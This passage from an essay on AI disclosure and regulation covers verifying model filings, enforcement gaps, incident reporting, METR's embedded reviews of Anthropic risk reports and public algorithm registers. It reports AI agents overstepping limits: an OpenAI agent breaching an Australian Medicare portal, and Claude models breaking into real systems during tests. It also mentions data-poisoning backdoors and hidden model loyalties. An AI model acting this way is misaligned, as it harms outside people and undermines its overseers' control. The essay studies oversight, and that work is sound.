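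Trusted hardware is closer to everyday use. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement of which code and weights they loaded. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that running in the sealed area slowed typical language-model requests on Nvidia's chips by less than 7%.

But the regulator then has to trust the chip. In 2025 an attack called TEE.fail used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors, which made it possible to forge such statements. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a company under inspection would have, since it usually owns the machines or rents them from a business partner.

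### Proving what data went in

Training data is harder to verify than weights. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* separates the question of whether the company used the data it handed over from the question of whether it handed over everything it used. Officials can test the first to some extent, because a model usually predicts text it was trained on better than other text. They can hardly test the second without knowing what might be missing.

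Authors can sometimes help check a filing by planting "canaries" in their work, such as a unique made-up phrase. If tests later show that a model has memorized the phrase, the company almost certainly trained on that work. This only helps authors who planned ahead, and a company might filter the phrases out.

A proof of training could in principle solve both problems. The company would publish a fingerprint of its dataset before training, then prove that every training step used only data from that set. If the company had secretly added pirated books, it couldn't produce a valid proof.

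Proofs of training currently take too long to generate for large models. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports about 15 minutes per training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million weights. Ten thousand steps at that speed would take 104 days, and a model with 10 billion weights is a thousand times larger.

A company could instead save copies of the weights during training and let an inspector repeat a few stretches of it, which would take less computing. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a scheme along these lines. The inspector has to see the data and the weights, so the company gives up much more secrecy. Spot checks can also miss small changes. If a company hid something in one of 1,000 stretches and the inspector repeated 20 of them, the chance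 of finding it would be 2%. The 250 documents that can plant a backdoor would fit easily into one stretch. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) had already described ways to fake an earlier scheme of this kind with little computing.

Another weakness, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, is that fingerprints work only for exact matches. A novel with one comma removed has a completely different fingerprint. A company could honestly prove that a publisher's file was not in its training data, even though it had trained on a slightly different copy.

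All of these methods authenticate a model without explaining it. Some of the models in AuditBench had a secret geopolitical loyalty. If a company filed a model like that, a perfect proof would confirm that the public was getting the model in the filing, but it wouldn't reveal the loyalty.

### The enforcement gap

Someone also has to carry out the checks and act on the results. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* uses "enforcement gap" to mean the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone does to make sure the disclosures are accurate. Its main example is the American food label, which many people have proposed as a model for AI.

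Food labels should be much easier to check than AI filings, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a box of cereal. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration randomly sampled products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

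California's AB 2013, the law on training data summaries, has even weaker enforcement. It doesn't put any agency in charge. The state's attorney general can probably enforce it through a general law on unfair competition, but the maximum penalty under that law is $2,500 per violation. A company that admits to using copyrighted books or personal data gives other people evidence for a much more expensive lawsuit, so a vague summary is safer.

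The first summaries suggest that companies have understood this. OpenAI's is short and mentions sources such as "publicly available data". Google issued one brief statement for all its generative AI services, saying that its datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail, but not enough for an author to find out whether the company had used a particular book. xAI, which makes Grok, sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

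Competitors sometimes try to do the regulator's work. The pomegranate juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over allegedly misleading claims about the pomegranate in one of Coca-Cola's drinks. The US Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2014, but a jury later found for Coca-Cola. A similar case about training data would be even harder to win, because a rival can buy and test a drink but can't buy the dataset.

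*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* recommends giving one agency clear responsibility and enough money, and setting penalties in proportion to the violation. It also advises lawmakers not to require unverifiable disclosures unless they also create a way to verify them. AB 2013 meets none of these recommendations.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's experience shows that a disclosure law can achieve little even when anyone can check compliance online. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers that rely heavily on automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote. They must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool.

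The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't ban tools with a low one.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

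Nobody can say how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply. An employer that decides it doesn't has no audit to publish. Almost all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, but employers with bad results also had an obvious reason to conclude that the law didn't apply to them.

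New York City did little to check whether companies were complying with Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of the city department responsible for enforcing it. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls didn't reach the right department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

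Complaints are a poor way to enforce a law like this, because rejected applicants often don't know that software was involved. The fines, at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, also give a large employer little reason to worry. But the auditors looked more carefully than the department and found 16 more possible violations, without needing any knowledge of neural networks.

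### Incidents that only the company knows about

A filing describes a system, so a regulator can't use even an accurate one to find out what the system did last week. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

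For three months, Australian officials couldn't investigate the breach, warn anyone or ask OpenAI to change anything, because they didn't know it had happened. They depended on OpenAI both to notice the breach and to tell them about it, so it makes little difference to them which of the two was slow.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This was useful, but OpenAI chose what to publish and when, and outsiders can't tell how many cases it left out or never noticed. A company that searches hard for incidents and reports them all will also appear more dangerous than one that doesn't search.

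Reporting deadlines like California's shorten the delay, but regulators still depend on companies for the information. An Australian official would have no right to see a report filed in California.

Regulators can get some evidence from other sources, including employees and the organisations whose systems an agent has entered. The Medicare portal presumably kept its own access logs, and reading them could help a government learn of the next break-in sooner.

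## Who reads the filings and what they are used for

An accurate filing is only useful if the officials who receive it can understand it. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the company behind Douyin, "had to rely on a mix of metaphors and simplified language" to explain its algorithms to officials from the CAC, China's internet regulator.

A metaphor can be good enough for some decisions. If someone compares a video feed to a waiter who remembers what each customer ordered, an official can sensibly ask what happens to a customer who keeps ordering the same thing. But the official can't use the comparison to check a number in the filing, and has to rely on the company to point out where the comparison is inaccurate.

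This was one meeting, in 2022 or earlier, and the CAC seems to have learned a lot since. Pi and colleagues think its requirements for different types of algorithm show a sophisticated understanding of the technology. Some of that understanding came from AI companies, which helped to draft the national standard. Judging the answers on a form is also harder than writing a good form.

The expertise a regulator needs depends on the question. Any careful reader can notice that a company has no contract for data it says it bought. But a regulator needs specialists to judge whether a probe has detected lying or only something correlated with it, and those specialists could probably earn far more at the company they are inspecting.

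### Government bodies with technical staff

Few governments have an institution where such specialists could work. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that only 28 had independent bodies to oversee AI.

Some of the best evidence of the UK AI Security Institute's skills is its published research, including work on data poisoning and sandbagging. But the institute isn't a regulator, and has relied on companies to give it access voluntarily.

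That access can be broad. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

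No official could have learned this from a filing, because neither Anthropic nor AISI knew it until the model ran. But the test also caused the problem it revealed, so a regulator that runs dangerous tests has to be good at containing them. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default.

The EU has more legal power, though there is no public account of the AI Office using it to evaluate a model. For cases against online platforms, the European Commission has the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a technical team within its research service that can work on internal documents and data the Commission has obtained by law. The Commission can also appoint outside experts.

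The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is more like AISI. It has tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

### Reading a risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has both reviewed Anthropic's documents and worked inside the company, so its experience is a useful guide to what a regulator would gain from each.

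Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much more detailed than a typical filing. One section argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) is low. Anthropic's argument includes these claims:

- Its models are unlikely to be very good at doing harm covertly.
- The misalignment it knows about should cause little harm.
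- It is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across the board.
- Its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the misalignment that remains.

For the third claim, Anthropic relies on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained these models, and its own alignment tests. From the experiments and the training analysis, it separately concludes only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". It also lists ways it could be wrong, such as that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

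In October, METR's reviewers assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to be very dangerous, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

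Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the company's assessment gives a result of "low risk" for 95% of safe models and 70% of dangerous ones. (These numbers are invented.) After a "low risk" result, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 7.6%

The assessment has hardly changed the chance that the model is dangerous. If only 10% of dangerous models got a "low risk" result, the same result would reduce that chance to about 1.2%. A regulator therefore needs to know how often the company's methods miss a dangerous model, and nobody can measure this well without a collection of dangerous models to test them on.

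Limited capabilities are also a poor reason for long-term confidence, because the next model will be more capable. A regulator that accepted the July conclusion would have to revisit it within months.

Examples that Anthropic included in the internal report but withheld from the public version led METR's reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official with only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring more than METR did. This is a good argument for confidential filings, since a company can tell a regulator things it won't publish.

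### Working inside the company

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun to get nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team. As 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and it can't veto publication of their risk analysis. It can still require redactions.

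This was a big change from a month earlier, when METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one Anthropic employee and ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible. Anthropic could review and edit the summary. A diligent regulator could get much the same information from a good filing and a test account.

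Greater access let METR question Anthropic's judgement on a specific point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data from Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Regulators care about this kind of finding because companies promise to take precautions when a model reaches a threshold.

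The public got much less. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to trust METR about much of that evidence.

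Redactions had mattered less in the spring for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about what it meant, even though they had seen everything.

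In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks this uncertainty is a reason to be careful with words like "auditing" and "verifying". An accountant can audit a company's books because there are agreed rules for what they should contain. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or refute. More access doesn't remove this problem, but it lets people outside the company work on it.

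OpenAI followed in mid-November, announcing in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

All of these evaluators are private bodies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the arrangement to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

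The objection about authority is the most serious. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a bad report, and METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. The doubts about independence are reasonable too, but METR has criticised Anthropic. Before the October review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) then expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the criticism seems to have had some effect.

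Embedded evaluators also don't automatically help a regulator. Officials read the same redacted assessment as everyone else unless Anthropic chooses to share more or a law requires it to.

### What filings do without opening the black box

Most officials won't work inside Anthropic, and most filings will be much less detailed than its risk report. The filings can still be useful for purposes that don't require understanding a model.

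One use of the filings is to list what exists. Pi and colleagues argue that even poor individual entries are informative in bulk, because officials can see which kinds of AI are growing, which companies make them and where those companies are. The totals need careful reading, because some companies have a financial reason to register as many algorithms as they can. The city of Shenzhen, for example, offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan (roughly $140,000) per registered algorithm.

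Lists can also omit many systems. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared the Dutch government's register, which had 1,507 entries, with a European collection that listed 168 Dutch systems, and could match only nine. Some systems probably appear in both under different names, but an official who relied on either list would be likely to overlook some of the systems the Dutch government uses.

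A filing also gives the regulator a person to hold responsible. Pi and colleagues write that in China, failing to register can lead to fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible. A named manager who could be punished has a reason to find out what the system does before signing. The manager may be no better than anyone else at predicting what a large model will do, but can at least make sure someone has tested it.

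Officials can also use filing to control who enters the market, as they do in China. They can keep a product out simply because its papers are missing.

Preparing a disclosure can make a company examine itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

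Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic had found the missing transcripts itself while preparing to show them to somebody else, so this did not depend on METR discovering anything.

*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) describes research by Nieuwenhuizen on the Dutch registers, which found that registering a system also makes civil servants think about whether it is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. Nieuwenhuizen calls this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise".

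A filing also puts the company's claims on record, where someone may later prove them false. X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk, which regulators could compare with what Grok's users did a few months later. This works best for precise claims, such as Meituan's statement that it uses the longest of four delivery estimates. A promise to "value couriers' safety" would be very hard to disprove.

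Finally, officials can use one filing to decide what to ask for next. Sheehan and Du write that before the registry, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know". Even a rough description of an algorithm can alert them to a gap in their knowledge, and the registry gives them a place to add further requirements. Officials have since extended the registry to generative AI. In 2025 they also built the rules on labelling AI-generated content into the same procedure, according to Pi and colleagues. A draft regulation on humanlike chatbots also called for registration.

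Pi and colleagues mention a proposal to connect registers to incident reports. If several hospitals reported the same wrong dose, an official could look up which model their software uses and which other hospitals use it, then warn those hospitals before anyone had worked out why the model made the mistake.

### Transparency theatre

Critics call some registers "transparency theatre", meaning they look open but don't help anyone understand a system or hold its owner to account. Most of the evidence comes from public registers of AI used by governments.

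Some registers leave out the systems that people worry about most. Early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki mostly covered uncontroversial uses and excluded sensitive ones such as detecting welfare fraud and predicting crime, according to research by Cath and Jansen that Peljto and colleagues cite. Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5% of the Dutch entries included an assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights, and watchdogs and oversight authorities told Nieuwenhuizen that the information was of limited use to them.

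Peljto and colleagues audited two German platforms. The first, the federal government's register, listed 115 active systems in May 2026 and 205 others that were planned, in development or being retired. It had fields for data protection impact assessments, but these were empty for every system they analysed, with no explanation. It gave each system a risk classification without explaining how it was decided. The second platform, which mainly promotes AI research and business, listed 1,305 projects and published no risk classifications.

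Other countries' registers have similar gaps. Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from registers and similar collections around the world, and sorted what they asked for into 23 kinds of information:

| What the register asks about | Registers that ask |
|---|---|
| The system's name and who is responsible for it | All of them |
| How to appeal against a decision | The US |
| Risks | The Netherlands and the US |
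| Evaluation by outsiders | France and the US |
| Legal basis | France and the Netherlands |

The American register had fields for 21 of the 23 kinds, the most of any register, but on average agencies had filled in each one for only 55% of systems. Several registers with very few fields had complete entries, so a government could improve its completion rate by removing the difficult ones.

The British register publishes more about each system than China's, but unchecked entries can go out of date, as the one for the police tool DARAT did. Pi and colleagues quote a House of Lords report that called for regular reviews of the register and some penalty for missing or incomplete entries.

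Critics can fairly say that many of these registers are currently for show, but that isn't a good reason to abandon them. The German register is voluntary and the British one has no penalties, but a government could change either. An empty field can also be useful, because a journalist can ask why it is empty. Peljto and colleagues mention a proposal that would require agencies to explain any missing information, which would make the question harder to avoid.

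Public registers may also have been aimed at the wrong readers. Few people will look up the software behind their parking fine, and Nieuwenhuizen recommends writing entries for intermediaries, such as watchdogs, who can interpret them for everyone else. In Britain, Amnesty International has used register entries to investigate police algorithms.

It's hard to say whether the charge applies to China. Officials test chatbots, so filing is clearly more than a performance there. For recommendation algorithms, the public sees a short description but not most of the filing or what officials do with it, so outsiders can't tell whether the process is a serious inspection or a formality.

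### The risks of telling the state

The most obvious danger of disclosure is that a government will use it to control speech. For example, a Chinese official who thinks a chatbot's list of blocked keywords is too short can ask for additions. According to Sheehan and Du, the registry reinforces the Communist Party's role as the final judge of what counts as a risk. They compare the registry to China's early internet controls, which many people thought were futile until officials learned enough to tighten them. Being able to keep adding requirements to a registry helps any regulator, but a government can also use that ability to censor.

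One reply is that censors don't need filings. China controlled what people could say online long before 2022, and an official can decide what to censor in a chatbot by reading its answers. The power to refuse approval matters more than the filings, especially when the grounds for refusing are vague. A law could give a regulator the same documents but let it intervene only for specified harms, such as discrimination or physical danger, and let companies challenge its decisions in court. That would be much safer, but these limits would do little without independent courts.

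Companies also fear leaks. Anthropic's redactions suggest that even a written assessment of a company's research could help its rivals. Leaked weights would be worse, because other people could use the model without its safety training. A regulator that kept the weights of every leading model in one place would be a very attractive target for spies, and governments don't always protect their own systems well. In June, for example, an OpenAI agent entered a government-run Medicare portal.

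It is probably best to leave the weights on the company's own computers. Officials can examine the model there and take away their results, plus a fingerprint of the weights to identify the version they examined. METR already works at Anthropic on company hardware, but under this arrangement the company may be able to see what the inspectors are testing. Documents are harder to protect this way because officials need to keep them. A regulator can still limit who reads them and punish staff who pass them on.

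Disclosure can also give people false reassurance. A user who sees a filing number may assume that the government has found the product safe, when officials may only have checked that the form was complete. Companies can encourage this mistake. For example, a summary of METR's October review could accurately say that METR agreed the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but leave out that METR found the evidence inadequate. A regulator can reduce this danger by publishing what it checked and what it didn't next to the number, although it can't stop people from reading only the number.

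The public also sees little of what companies disclose to a state. Sheehan and Du note that Chinese citizens aren't invited to judge whether an algorithm is biased, because the government reserves that judgment for itself. Governments elsewhere can also be secretive about the algorithms they use. Adams and colleagues found that fewer than one in five countries require governments to disclose them.

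Companies need some secrecy to be candid, but Britain's experience suggests that governments could publish more than they do. Its register has a short summary of each tool and a longer technical account. Pi and colleagues write that during the pilot, officials planned to share the longer account only on request, but they now publish both by default. Because both are public, outsiders could discover that the DARAT entry was years out of date. If the private part of a Chinese filing were equally out of date, only the company and the CAC could notice.
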